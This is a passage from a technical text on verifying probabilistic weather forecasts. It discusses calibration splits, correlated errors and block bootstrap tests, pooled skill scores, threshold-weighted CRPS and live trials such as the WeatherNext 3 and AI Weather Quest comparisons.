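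One would expect this if the networks memorise whatever they cannot predict, since more of the weather is unpredictable five days ahead. Park and colleagues reduced the overfitting by also training the networks on easier versions of the task, in which the networks receive a noisy copy of the future state. For one design, this lowered the CRPS by 9% at three days but by less than 1% at 12 hours. Evaluators should check calibration separately for each lead time, because good calibration on the first day is weak evidence of good calibration on the fifth.

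### Partial leaks through the validation year

Most developers know not to report calibration on the training data, but they more easily overlook that a validation period also loses some of its value each time they use it.

One such use is early stopping, in which the developer ends training when the score on validation data stops improving. Baran and Mihalina used a random 20% of their 2017 data for this. If they drew individual cases instead of whole days, nearly every validation case has a counterpart in the training data from the same station and forecast run. The validation score can then keep improving after the score on new weather has started to worsen, in which case training stops too late and the learned spread is too small. Their results for 2018 are still valid because they did not use that year's data to decide when to stop training.

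A more direct leak occurs when a developer uses 2023 to choose between networks, scales the winner's standard deviations to get the right coverage in 2023, and then presents the PIT histogram for 2023. The scaling guarantees that this histogram has the right width, as in the training period. The winner's low errors in 2023 are also partly due to luck, so the scaling factor will tend to be slightly too small for other years.

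With thousands of cases and a single factor, the damage is usually much smaller than from reusing training data. The larger risk is that 2023 was an unusual year. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1.8 °C in 2023 to 2.0 °C in 2024, the 90% intervals will contain 90% of the readings in 2023 but only 86% in 2024, a drop that the 2023 histogram could not have shown.

### A separate calibration split

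The remedy is to give each decision its own data:

1. Fit the coefficients or weights on the training period.
2. Decide when to stop and which version to keep on the validation period.
3. Fit the correction of the spread on a calibration split.
4. Report calibration on the test period.

CLARA, the small network for Korean stations, follows this scheme for the spread. Yi and Seo keep the last 15% of each training window out of training. After training, they compute one factor per lead time from these data. For a single variable, the squared factor would be the average of

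(observation − predicted mean)² / predicted variance,

which is 1 if the stated variance is right. CLARA predicts five variables jointly, so they use the corresponding squared distance in five dimensions, which should average 5, and divide it by 5. They then multiply all the standard deviations by the factor, which leaves the correlations between the variables unchanged.

Before the correction, this distance averaged 4.2 at one hour and 6.3 at 12 hours in the first six test seasons. CLARA's forecasts were therefore too wide at one hour, the shortest lead time, and too narrow at 12 hours. The correction roughly halved the average deviation from 5 at both lead times, from 0.78 to 0.45 at one hour and from 1.32 to 0.61 at 12 hours, and reduced it at five of the six lead times. The energy score hardly changed.

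The season may be one reason a deviation remained. The training window ends just before the test season, so its last 15% covers late winter and spring for a summer test, and late summer and autumn for a winter test. The method assumes that the same factor applies in the calibration and test periods. A calibration split from the same season a year earlier would avoid the mismatch but would use older data.

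Yi and Seo also used the calibration split to choose between several ways of representing the pressure variables. To keep this choice separate from fitting the factors, they divided the split at its midpoint, fitted the factors on the earlier half, and compared the representations on the later half.

A calibration split reduces the data available for training, in CLARA's case by about three and a half to four and a half months out of 23 to 29. These are the most recent months, which usually best resemble the test season's climate and station network. A very short split makes the factor too noisy. With 50 independent cases and normal errors, the factor has a standard error of about 10%, and halving that error takes 200 cases.

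When training takes little compute, cross-fitting avoids the loss. A developer with five years of data trains five models, each omitting a different year, and computes the factor from the models' forecasts for the years they omitted. The developer then trains the final model on all five years. Its errors should be slightly smaller than those of the five models, so the factor will be a little too large, which is safer than too small.

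A single factor can't repair a skewed distribution or thin tails. For a more flexible correction, Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, fit a smooth curve to the PIT values of past forecasts and multiply the new forecast's density by it. If 16% of past observations fell in the top tenth of the forecast distribution, the corrected forecast gives that range a probability of about 16% instead of 10%.

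Graziani and colleagues assume that current forecasts have the same faults as those in the archive. An archive of forecasts for the training period violates this assumption because its histogram is nearly flat, so the method would leave current forecasts uncorrected. The archive must therefore contain only forecasts for periods the model was not trained on. Evaluating the corrected forecasts then requires a third period.

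### Training and evaluating with the same score

Developers train many of these models to minimise the CRPS and then report the CRPS when they evaluate them. Bröcker and colleagues list as open questions whether this is circular and whether evaluators should use a different score from the one used in training, or whether that would unfairly disadvantage some models.

Switching to another score does not make training data independent. Baran and Mihalina's larger network for all cases was trained on the CRPS, and its CRPS was 11% worse in the test year than in the training year. Its training RMSE was about as misleading, even though the training did not target it. The network's RMSE was 10% worse in the test year, compared with 1% for the raw ensemble.

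The same score can be used for training and for testing on new data without damaging circularity, because the test year's readings had no influence on the network and the CRPS is a proper score. Statisticians have long worked this way. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013), for example, fits one of its wind distributions by the CRPS and another by maximum likelihood, that is, by the logarithmic score.

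A model trained on the evaluation score has an advantage over one trained on another score, which is fair if the evaluation score reflects what users need. Given enough data, a model that could represent the true distribution would learn it from any strictly proper score. Real models are imperfect, so training on different scores leads to different compromises. CLARA is trained on the logarithmic score, but its main evaluation uses the energy score. When Yi and Seo lowered the minimum uncertainty the network could predict for each variable, the logarithmic score improved at all six lead times, but the energy score got worse at five of them.

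*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares two versions of HRRRCast, a regional machine-learning model. One was trained using the CRPS, and the other is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a weather map step by step. The diffusion ensemble was underdispersed for many variables and lead times, while the CRPS version's spread matched its errors much more closely. But the diffusion model produced sharper and more coherent storms, so the developers do not consider the CRPS version better for every purpose.

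Training on a score can also encourage faults that the score does not measure. WeatherNext 3 is trained on the CRPS at each point separately, and Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that this lets the model "cheat" on the relationships between points. Individual ensemble members show hexagonal patterns that follow the model's internal grid, and their station temperatures jump at six-hour boundaries. A member may also be too warm or too cold over the whole globe. These faults do not necessarily worsen the average CRPS at single stations, but they matter to anyone adding up electricity demand over a country.

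An evaluator can guard against this by adding at least one score that none of the compared models was trained on. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues computed the CRPS of rainfall averages and maxima over areas of different sizes, and found no systematic loss of skill for larger areas. The evaluator should choose the extra scores before the test. Bröcker and colleagues point out that forecast providers have an incentive to overrate their forecasts, and can do so even with objective scores by choosing the ones that make the forecasts look best.

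### Comparing the two histograms

Comparing the training histogram with the test histogram narrows down the cause of a fault. The table applies when both histograms pool the same stations and seasons.

| Training period | Test period | Likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | Flat | Good calibration on average, although errors in different seasons or regions may cancel |
| Flat | U-shaped | Overfitting or ignored uncertainty in the coefficients; a test year with larger errors; new biases of opposite sign in different seasons |
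| Flat | Humped | A test year with smaller errors, or a correction that adds too much spread |
| Flat | Sloping | A real change between the periods, such as warming, a model upgrade or a moved station |
| U-shaped | U-shaped | A distribution with the wrong shape, a limit on how far the spread can grow, or biases that differ between seasons; for a raw ensemble, also too little spread or observation error |
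| Sloping | Sloping | No freely fitted intercept, a fit that stopped too early, or an error in units, heights or times |

The pattern in the second row is the most common and the hardest to interpret, because overfitting and a more difficult year produce the same U shape. A forecast that was not trained on either period can serve as a control, as the raw ensemble did in Baran and Mihalina's data.

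Swapping the training and test periods gives a clearer answer where retraining is feasible. If the errors were larger in the test year, a model trained on that year and tested on the earlier period will have intervals that are too wide, and its test histogram will have a hump. If the cause is overfitting, the test histogram will be U-shaped whichever period is used for training. Adding training data is a further check, since it should shrink a gap caused by overfitting but has no consistent effect on one caused by an unusual year.

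## How much a test year can prove

A test year with one forecast a day at 500 stations yields 182,500 pairs of forecasts and readings. These contain far less evidence than 182,500 independent pairs would, because neighbouring stations and successive days share the same weather. If a model misplaces a cold front over Germany, the error appears at every station near the front and may partly persist the next day. An evaluator who treats the pairs as independent will find almost any difference between two models convincing.

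### From 182,500 pairs to 156 independent days

Suppose Model B's CRPS averages 0.02 °C lower than Model A's. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.63 °C across individual forecast-observation pairs, and the differences at any two stations on the same day have a correlation of 0.1.

With m stations and a correlation of r between them, the average over the stations is only as precise as an average over

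m / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent stations. For 500 stations this is about 10, and 5,000 stations would not raise it further, because the limit is 1/r. The daily averages therefore have a standard deviation of 0.63/√10 ≈ 0.20 °C.

The 365 daily averages are not independent either. Suppose the correlation is ρ = 0.4 from one day to the next and fades to 0.16 after two days and 0.064 after three. The effective number of days is then

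n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) = 365 × 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 156.

| Treated as independent | Number | Standard error | Size of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 182,500 | 0.0015 °C | 13.6 standard errors |
| Every day | 365 | 0.0105 °C | 1.9 standard errors |
| Days, allowing for their correlation | 156 | 0.0160 °C | 1.25 standard errors |

If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference of 1.25 standard errors or more in about one year in five. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.01 to 0.05 °C, so Model A may be the better one. The same difference would reach two standard errors in a test of about two and a half years.

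Cities such as New York and Philadelphia often have the same weather, so *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) averages the difference in squared error over all cities on each date and tests the resulting daily series. The betting market's advantage of about 10% over the US National Blend of Models is large enough to remain significant at the 1% level.

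### Why evaluators test the difference between scores

Scores vary a great deal with the weather because some days are hard for every model to forecast. *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (2025) points out that this makes the uncertainty of a single model's score very large and of little use for comparing models. The relevant quantity is the uncertainty of the difference between two models' scores.

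In the example, each model's daily CRPS might have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two models' scores. The daily difference in CRPS then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2 × 0.08) = 0.20 °C. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would use 0.71 °C and need about 12 times as many days to detect the same difference.

### The paired block bootstrap

The bootstrap that Siegert and colleagues applied to training data also works on test data, where it shows how much a score difference varies from one resample to the next. Drawing single days would break up spells of similar weather and make the result look too certain, so evaluators draw blocks of consecutive days. Metzl and colleagues did this for their rain forecasts over Germany, which cover May to October 2020:

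1. Divide the test period into seven-day calendar blocks. This gives 27 blocks, some of them incomplete, and every case from a given week goes into the same block.
2. Draw 27 blocks at random, allowing repeats. On average about ten of the original weeks are missing from a draw, while others appear two or more times.
3. Compute the scores of both models from these same blocks, and take the difference. Using the same blocks for both is what makes the method paired.
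4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The test set has 122,644 cases, but the width of the interval depends on how much the results vary between 27 weeks.

Pairing can also reveal a difference between two models whose separate intervals overlap. Metzl and colleagues summarise each rank histogram with a number between −1 and 1, which is negative if the observations fall too low in the ensemble. On the even test set, it was −0.065 for the model trained on mostly rainy cases (interval −0.079 to −0.051) and −0.045 for the model trained on an even sample (interval −0.060 to −0.030). These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.017 to 0.023, far from zero.

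Blocks need to be long enough to preserve the correlation between days, but short enough that the year contains many of them. For the 365 days with a correlation of 0.4, drawing single days gives a standard error about 35% too small on average. Seven-day blocks reduce the shortfall to about 8%, and 14-day blocks to about 5%, but 30-day blocks do no better because a year contains only 12 of them. If the correlation lasts longer, as it may for forecasts several weeks ahead, the blocks must be longer too.

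### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test reaches a similar answer with a formula. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the test statistic as

t = √n × D̄ / σ̂,

where D̄ is the mean of n daily score differences and σ̂² estimates their variance, including the effect of correlation between days. If the two models have the same expected score, t is approximately standard normal for large n, and values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time.

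The result depends on how the evaluator estimates σ̂². Let γⱼ be the covariance between differences j days apart. A common choice for forecasts k days ahead is

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 (γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁).

The reasoning is that the errors of ideal forecasts k days ahead are correlated only if the forecasts are less than k days apart. For one-day forecasts, the formula contains only γ₀, so it ignores all correlation between days. In the example it gives t = 1.9, the same value as for 365 independent days.

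Another estimator includes more lags, with weights that decline to zero at a lag equal to the fourth root of n, rounded down. For 365 days that lag is four, and t falls to 1.43. Only an estimate that includes the whole correlation gives 1.25. Lerch and colleagues consider the assumption behind the common choice reasonable, but acknowledge that it may fail in practice. Real models are not ideal, and one that is too cold in every high-pressure system will have correlated errors for as long as the system lasts. It is safer to compute the correlations first and include every lag at which they are clearly above zero.

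For a whole network, the test can use the daily averages over all stations, as *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* does for each group of stations. Finding where one model is better requires a separate test at every station, and some of these will be significant by chance. If two models are equally good, tests at the 5% level will show a difference at about 50 of 1,000 stations. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, criticises the widespread practice of reporting all such results without adjustment.

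The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the stations reported as significant. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. The largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold becomes the cut-off, and every station with a p-value at or below the cut-off counts as significant. The example has five stations.

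| Station | p-value | Limit | Significant at 5% without correction | Significant with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

*Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) combined the Diebold–Mariano test with this correction, as did Feik and colleagues and *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026). The correction does not make the stations independent. A month of weather that happens to suit one model can still produce a region of significant stations, so such a region on a map is weaker confirmation than it looks.

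### What a different year would have shown

The bootstrap and the Diebold–Mariano test both use only the weather of the test period. If the winter had no long cold spell, none of the 10,000 resamples will have one either. The interval shows how much the result could vary in a period with the same kinds of weather, but not what the result would have been in a different year.

Suppose the true difference between the two models varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.02 °C, because one is better in mild westerly winters and the other in cold, calm ones. The standard error for the long-run difference is then √(0.016² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.026 °C, so the observed difference of 0.02 °C is only 0.8 standard errors. More stations would not help, but five test years would reduce the standard error to 0.011 °C. A single year provides no estimate of the variation between years.

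Bröcker and colleagues note that evaluations of machine-learning weather models have covered a few years at most, which is short compared with the timescales of the atmosphere. They recommend caution, and bootstrapping or cross-validation over several years. Consistent results across separate seasons, like CLARA's in its eight test seasons, are better evidence than a very small p-value from a single season.

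The intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Metzl and colleagues trained each model once, and note that their bootstrap does not cover these differences. A developer can measure them by training the same network several times from different random starting weights.

### ECMWF's two ensembles at 9,246 stations

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, with its machine-learning ensemble, the AIFS. It uses live forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground, with 50 members from each model and lead times from one to 15 days. Of 16,367 stations, it keeps the 9,246 that had readings on at least 95% of the dates. The data begin on 1 July 2025, when the AIFS ensemble became operational, and the test covers the 79 days from 13 September to 30 November.

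They scored the raw ensembles and two kinds of post-processing, both trained on a rolling 60-day window. One was EMOS with a normal distribution cut off at zero, fitted separately at each station. The other was quantile regression, which estimates 50 quantiles of the distribution without assuming its shape. It has more coefficients, so they fitted it to 100 groups of similar stations.

The table gives the CRPS of the AIFS relative to the IFS and the results of Diebold–Mariano tests at the individual stations.

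| Forecasts | CRPS of the AIFS | IFS significantly better | AIFS significantly better | No significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw, day 1 | 4.6% worse | 35% | 29% | 36% |
| Raw, day 10 | 3.7% worse | 29% | 23% | 47% |
| EMOS, day 1 | 2.7% worse | 18% | 7% | 75% |
| EMOS, day 10 | 0.1% better | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| Quantile regression, day 1 | 2.8% worse | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| Quantile regression, day 10 | Equal | 10% | 9% | 81% |

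The raw IFS had a better average CRPS than the raw AIFS at every lead time. Kocsis and Baran suggest that its finer grid, about 9 km compared with 30 km for the AIFS, may be part of the reason. But the raw AIFS was significantly better at 29% of the stations on day 1, probably because each model's biases vary from place to place. Post-processing removes much of this bias. Both raw ensembles also had a worse average CRPS than climatology, so the comparison of post-processed forecasts is more relevant to a user at a station.

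At more than 70% of the stations, the difference between the IFS and the AIFS was not significant after post-processing. The average over all stations gives a clearer result, because much of the noise at individual stations cancels. Kocsis and Baran resampled this average 2,000 times, using blocks of random length. With EMOS, the IFS was significantly better up to day 4 and again on day 15. The AIFS was slightly better from day 5 to day 12, but not significantly.

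A non-significant result at a station does not mean that the two models are equally good there. With 79 days, a difference has to be about twice as large as in a full year to be significant. If the daily differences had a correlation of 0.4 from one day to the next, the 79 days would give about as much information as 34 independent days.

Some of the significant results are probably due to chance. Kocsis and Baran used one-sided tests at the 5% level and mention no correction for testing many stations. If they tested each station in both directions, about 10% of stations would show a significant difference even if the models were equally good everywhere. For EMOS on day 10, they found significant differences at 16% of stations, split evenly between the models, which is not far above 10%.

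The overall average also doesn't show regional differences, because about 81% of the stations lie north of 20°N. In the tropics, at every lead time, the AIFS with EMOS was significantly better at more stations than the IFS was. On day 10, for example, the AIFS with EMOS was significantly better at 14% of stations and the IFS at 5%.

An earlier comparison by the AIFS developers shows why one autumn is not enough. According to Kocsis and Baran, it covered February to September 2024 and found the raw AIFS significantly better for wind in the northern extratropics and the tropics. In their own later study, the raw IFS performed better at more stations in both regions. The two studies used different sets of stations, so the difference in season may not explain the disagreement. Kocsis and Baran acknowledge that their period is short and misses some seasons, and ECMWF has since replaced both model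 versions.

### False skill from pooling different climates

A skill score requires a reference forecast, unlike a direct comparison of two models on the same cases, and a poorly chosen reference can make forecasts with no skill appear skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this with two imaginary islands where the best possible forecast is each island's distribution of past temperatures, so the skill should be zero. When they pooled the islands and used the average climate of both as the reference, the forecasts appeared skilful, and the apparent skill increased with the difference between the two climates.

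Suppose frost occurs on 80% of winter days at a mountain station and on 20% at a coastal station. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies forecasts 80% every day for the mountain and 20% every day for the coast. The average Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at both stations. Pooled over both, the frequency of frost is 50%, and a reference forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, entirely because the forecaster knows that frost is more common at the mountain station.

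Pooling also makes good and mediocre models look more alike. If Model A's Brier score is 10% lower than local climatology's at both stations and Model B's is 20% lower, Model B has twice Model A's skill relative to local climatology, but their skill scores against the pooled reference are 0.42 for Model A and 0.49 for Model B.

The effect can be large with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras evaluated 25 years of January and February forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours over the United States. They used the equitable threat score, a version of the critical success index that subtracts the hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they divided the grid points into six groups by how often such rain occurs, scored each group separately and took the weighted average.

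The remedy is a climatology specific to the station, the time of year and the time of day. In the frost example, the reference then has a Brier score of 0.16 at each station, and the skill is zero, as it should be. This climatology, too, should come from years outside the test.

Stations can carry unequal weight in a skill score even when each has its own reference. Suppose frost occurs on 50% of days at one station and 5% at another, and a model has a skill of 0.4 at the first and none at the second. The reference Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.0475, and the model's are 0.15 and 0.0475. Pooling the scores gives a skill of 0.34, because the station with frequent frost dominates both sums. Averaging the two skill scores gives 0.20. This average is easier to interpret, but when there are few cases, a single station where frost is very rare can distort it.

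Hamill and Juras also suggest defining events relative to the local climate, for example as a temperature above the station's own 90th percentile, so that the event has the same frequency everywhere. This does not help someone who needs to know about a fixed threshold, such as the wind speed at which a crane must stop. For any method, Hamill and Juras recommend scoring the climatological forecast itself to check that its skill is zero.

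### Why scoring only extreme cases rewards exaggeration

After a damaging storm, people ask which model predicted it. Evaluators do something similar when they score models only on the days with the strongest measured wind, as Chen and colleagues did for a high-wind subset in Northern Norway. Scoring only extreme events makes it a good strategy to always predict one, a problem that Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

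They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated cases. In each case, μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the observation comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. One forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. Another always issues the long-run distribution of the observations. A third, the exaggerator, knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. The last column shows the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is explained below.

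| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of observations | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Exaggerator | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The exaggerator scores by far the worst over all cases, but best on the highest 5% of observations. Those observations average about 2.1, partly because μ was high and partly by chance, which nobody could have predicted. The correct forecasts for these cases are therefore centred on only 0.7 on average, and the exaggerator's on 3.2, which is closer to what happened. The exaggerator does badly on the other 95% of cases, which the selection leaves out.

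The effect is strongest when the weather is hard to predict. When the unpredictable part is small in the same simulation, the correct forecaster still scores better, even on the extreme cases. Selecting cases by outcome should therefore do less harm when evaluating forecasts of temperature one day ahead than forecasts of heavy rain a week ahead.

Selecting cases by the forecast is legitimate because it uses only information available at the issue time. For example, an evaluator can score all the days on which at least one of the compared models gave a chance of 10% or more of gusts above 20 m/s. This sample includes the false alarms but leaves out storms for which every model gave a lower chance, so the evaluator should report the number of those storms separately.

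### The threshold-weighted CRPS

To emphasise extremes without selecting cases, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put the weight inside the integral of the CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The score stays proper because the weight w(x) depends on the threshold x and not on the observation y. To concentrate on values above a level r, the evaluator sets w(x) to 1 from r upwards and to 0 below it. The score then adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above r. Wessel and colleagues similarly scored every case, but against a fixed record temperature instead of a range of thresholds.

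For an ensemble, the evaluator replaces every member below r with r, does the same with the observation, and computes the ordinary CRPS. If r is 20 m/s, four members that predict gusts of 14, 18, 22 and 26 m/s become 20, 20, 22 and 26 m/s. The table compares this ensemble with an exaggerated version in which every member is 8 m/s higher.

| Measured gust | Original ensemble | Exaggerated ensemble |
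| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m/s | 2.25 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| 12 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 5.50 m/s |

The exaggerated ensemble scores slightly better on the stormy day but much worse on the calm one. Calm days far outnumber stormy ones, so exaggeration worsens the overall score. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted score restores the correct ranking.

Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, compare the threshold-weighted CRPS with an alternative that evaluates only the part of the forecast distribution above r, and only when the observation exceeds r. The alternative is also proper, but it is unaffected by the probability the model gave to exceeding r, and it is undefined for an ensemble with no member above r. For extreme weather, they recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS and a closely related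 score that is identical to it in this case.

Statisticians disagree about how much weighted scores help show that one model is better than another. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, Diebold–Mariano tests based on weighted scores generally detected the better forecast no more often than tests based on ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that a weighted score is useful when only one range of outcomes matters, because it can identify a model that is good in that range and poor elsewhere. A weighted score is therefore useful for deciding when to close a bridge in high winds, but people choosing a model for general use can rely mainly on the ordinary CRPS.

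Weighting also does not increase the number of storms in the test year. If r is a station's 95th percentile, a test year contains about 18 days above it, and these may belong to only six or seven storms. The calm days mainly provide information about false alarms. An evaluator should therefore report the number of separate storms alongside the score, and keep each storm within a single block when resampling.

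## Scoring forecasts as they are issued

With a held-out year, the evaluator must make sure that none of that year's weather reached the model, its inputs or the choice between its versions. A live trial, which scores forecasts as a service issues them, makes most of these checks unnecessary. In June, nobody can train a model on the coming August's temperatures, or choose a design because it suited that August, because the readings do not exist yet. Each forecast also starts from only the reports that have arrived, and if a run fails, its forecast stays missing.

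In a live trial, an evaluator can still pick the stations, the scores or the end date after seeing the results, so the trial needs rules fixed in advance, as a retrospective test does.

### The prequential principle

Philip Dawid's *Statistical Theory: The Prequential Approach* (1984) develops a theory of judging forecasts as they are issued. "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster issues a distribution P₁, sees the outcome y₁, issues P₂, sees y₂, and so on. According to Dawid's prequential principle, the assessment should depend only on the pairs (P₁, y₁), …, (Pₙ, yₙ). Two forecasters who issued the same distributions for the same outcomes therefore get the same assessment, regardless of how they produced them. The forecasts they would have issued had the weather been different do not affect the assessment.

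Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery adopted Dawid's rule that forecasts should be judged only on the forecasts themselves and the matching observations. In a live trial, time stamps show that no forecast used the outcome it was predicting, but in a retrospective test the evaluator has to demonstrate this.

The principle also allows the forecaster to learn during the evaluation. A service may refit its EMOS coefficients every day, or replace its model halfway through, and the pairs still give a valid score. But that score describes the service's performance over the whole period, which may differ from that of the model now in use. Suppose the old model had a CRPS of 1.2 °C over 200 days and its replacement had 1.0 °C over the next 165. The service's score for the year is 1.11 °C, but 1.0 °C is the better guide to next year if the two periods were equally hard to forecast.

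### The WeatherNext 3 trial of summer 2026

Google trained the production version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June 2026 so that it could learn from ECMWF's new model cycle. This left no past year to test it on, so Rasp and colleagues scored it on forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC from 1 July to 11 August 2026. They compared it with its predecessor WeatherNext 2, the second version of AIFS (ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble), and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using each system's published operational data.

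A trial held after every model's training has ended is also fair to models with different training periods. The second version of the AIFS was trained on some data from the new cycle, while WeatherNext 2 was not, although Rasp and colleagues give both the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 as the end of its training data. None of the models was trained on data from July 2026.

Rasp and colleagues rightly call the trial "quasi-real time". The last stages of training could finish only after the data for 30 June had arrived, so the final model cannot have existed when the first forecasts of 1 July were due. Someone must have run at least those forecasts later, from stored inputs. The training data included no weather from July, but for the first days the trial lacks the proof of this that forecasts issued on time would give.

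The station results come from airports that the developers excluded from training. WeatherNext 3's station forecasts had substantially lower errors than the AIFS's for temperature and relative humidity. WeatherNext 3 predicts wind speed only on a grid, and its CRPS for that variable was about 5% lower than the other systems'. The AIFS performed about as well as WeatherNext 2 for temperature and slightly worse for wind.

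WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better than the AIFS on average for the upper atmosphere in the first week, when both were scored against gridded analyses. Its advantage near the surface was also large, but part of it came from how the evaluators interpolated the AIFS fields and from the choice of reference. Scoring against station measurements avoids the problem with the reference. WeatherNext 3 also had a lower CRPS than the AIFS for rain, against both US radar and rain gauges, though the radar scores were noisy.

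The same paper's test on 2024 used a closely related version of the model. Both versions share the first eight of ten training stages, which use data up to the end of 2022. Only the last two stages, which make up less than 1% of the training steps, use later data.

| | Test on 2024 | Trial in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of training data | 31 December 2023 | 30 June 2026 |
| Period | A full year | Six weeks |
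| Compared systems | WeatherNext 2, physics-based ensemble | AIFS, WeatherNext 2, physics-based ensemble |
| Grid of the physics-based ensemble | 0.1° (about 11 km) | 0.25° (about 28 km) |
| Temperature at held-out airports | CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2 and 40% lower than the physics-based ensemble | Substantially lower error than the AIFS |
| Wind speed at held-out airports | CRPS 5% lower at short lead times | CRPS 5% lower |
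| References for rain | Satellite estimates, radar, gauges | Radar, gauges |

The agreement on wind speed suggests that the advantage in 2024 did not depend on leaks from that year. The temperature results are harder to compare because the two tests use different main competitors. The physics-based ensemble was also at a disadvantage in 2026, because its public data came on a coarser grid.

The six-week trial covers only one season, so it includes no northern winter, with its cold air in valleys and large storms, and no southern summer. If daily score differences have a correlation of 0.4, as in the previous section's example, the 42 days are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The trial could then establish only CRPS differences of about 0.09 °C or more, compared with 0.03 °C for a full year. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading too much into the smaller differences.

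The trial also began the day after the training data ended, so it cannot show how the model's accuracy changes as its training data gets older. It took place within three months of an ECMWF upgrade for which only WeatherNext 3 had training data. Some of WeatherNext 3's lead over WeatherNext 2 may therefore come from having that training data rather than from a better design.

### Public live comparisons

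Several organisations now publish live scores for many models. Their rankings measure different things, because the organisations differ in what they compare the forecasts against, the period over which they average scores, and how they treat missing data.

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. More than 45 teams took part in its first year, according to ECMWF. Each week, for every point on a global grid, teams submit the probabilities that temperature, pressure or rainfall will be in each fifth of its climatological distribution. As of 12 November 2026, they can also enter scored forecasts of tropical storm days and of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow eastward-moving pattern of tropical rain.

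Under the rules in ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the competition scores forecasts against ERA5T, the first release of the ERA5 reanalysis, except for tropical storms, which it scores against a database of storm tracks. It does not use station measurements. For the main variables, the score is a skill score based on the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and observed cumulative probabilities.

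Suppose a team gives 85% to the second-warmest fifth and 15% to the warmest. The outcome determines the score as follows.

| Observed week | Team's penalty | Climatology's penalty | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-warmest fifth | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Warmest fifth | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Coldest fifth | 3.02 | 1.20 | −1.52 |

The competition described in ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* requires teams to submit forecasts before the period they predict. For forecasts starting on Thursday 12 November 2026, submissions close at the end of Sunday 15 November, two weeks before the first forecast week begins on 30 November. ECMWF makes the forecasts public as soon as submissions close, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered them, and it publishes the scores on 18 December.

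The rules on inputs are less clear. The submission page allows any data with a time stamp no later than Thursday 00 UTC, even if they arrive afterwards, such as physics-based forecasts that become available two days late. But ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026), in force since 13 August, commit participants to using data available by the start date. Neither rule gives teams access to the outcome, but a team that follows the stricter rule could lose to one with a worse model that follows the looser rule.

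The competition publishes scores for each week and for 13-week periods. According to ECMWF's *Competition Structure*, the current period covers forecasts with start dates from 12 November 2026 to 4 February 2027. A model appears in the period ranking only if its team has submitted a forecast every week. All ranked models are therefore compared over the same weeks, but one missed submission excludes an otherwise good model.

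Each team may enter three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one. If a team's three models are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, the best score will average 0.85 standard deviations above their true level, an advantage that a team entering one model does not get.

Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks machine-learning and physics-based models together, updates the scores daily and provides an open toolkit for the evaluation. Anyone using its rankings to choose a model for a particular station should first check the methodology for the reference data, averaging window and treatment of missing runs.

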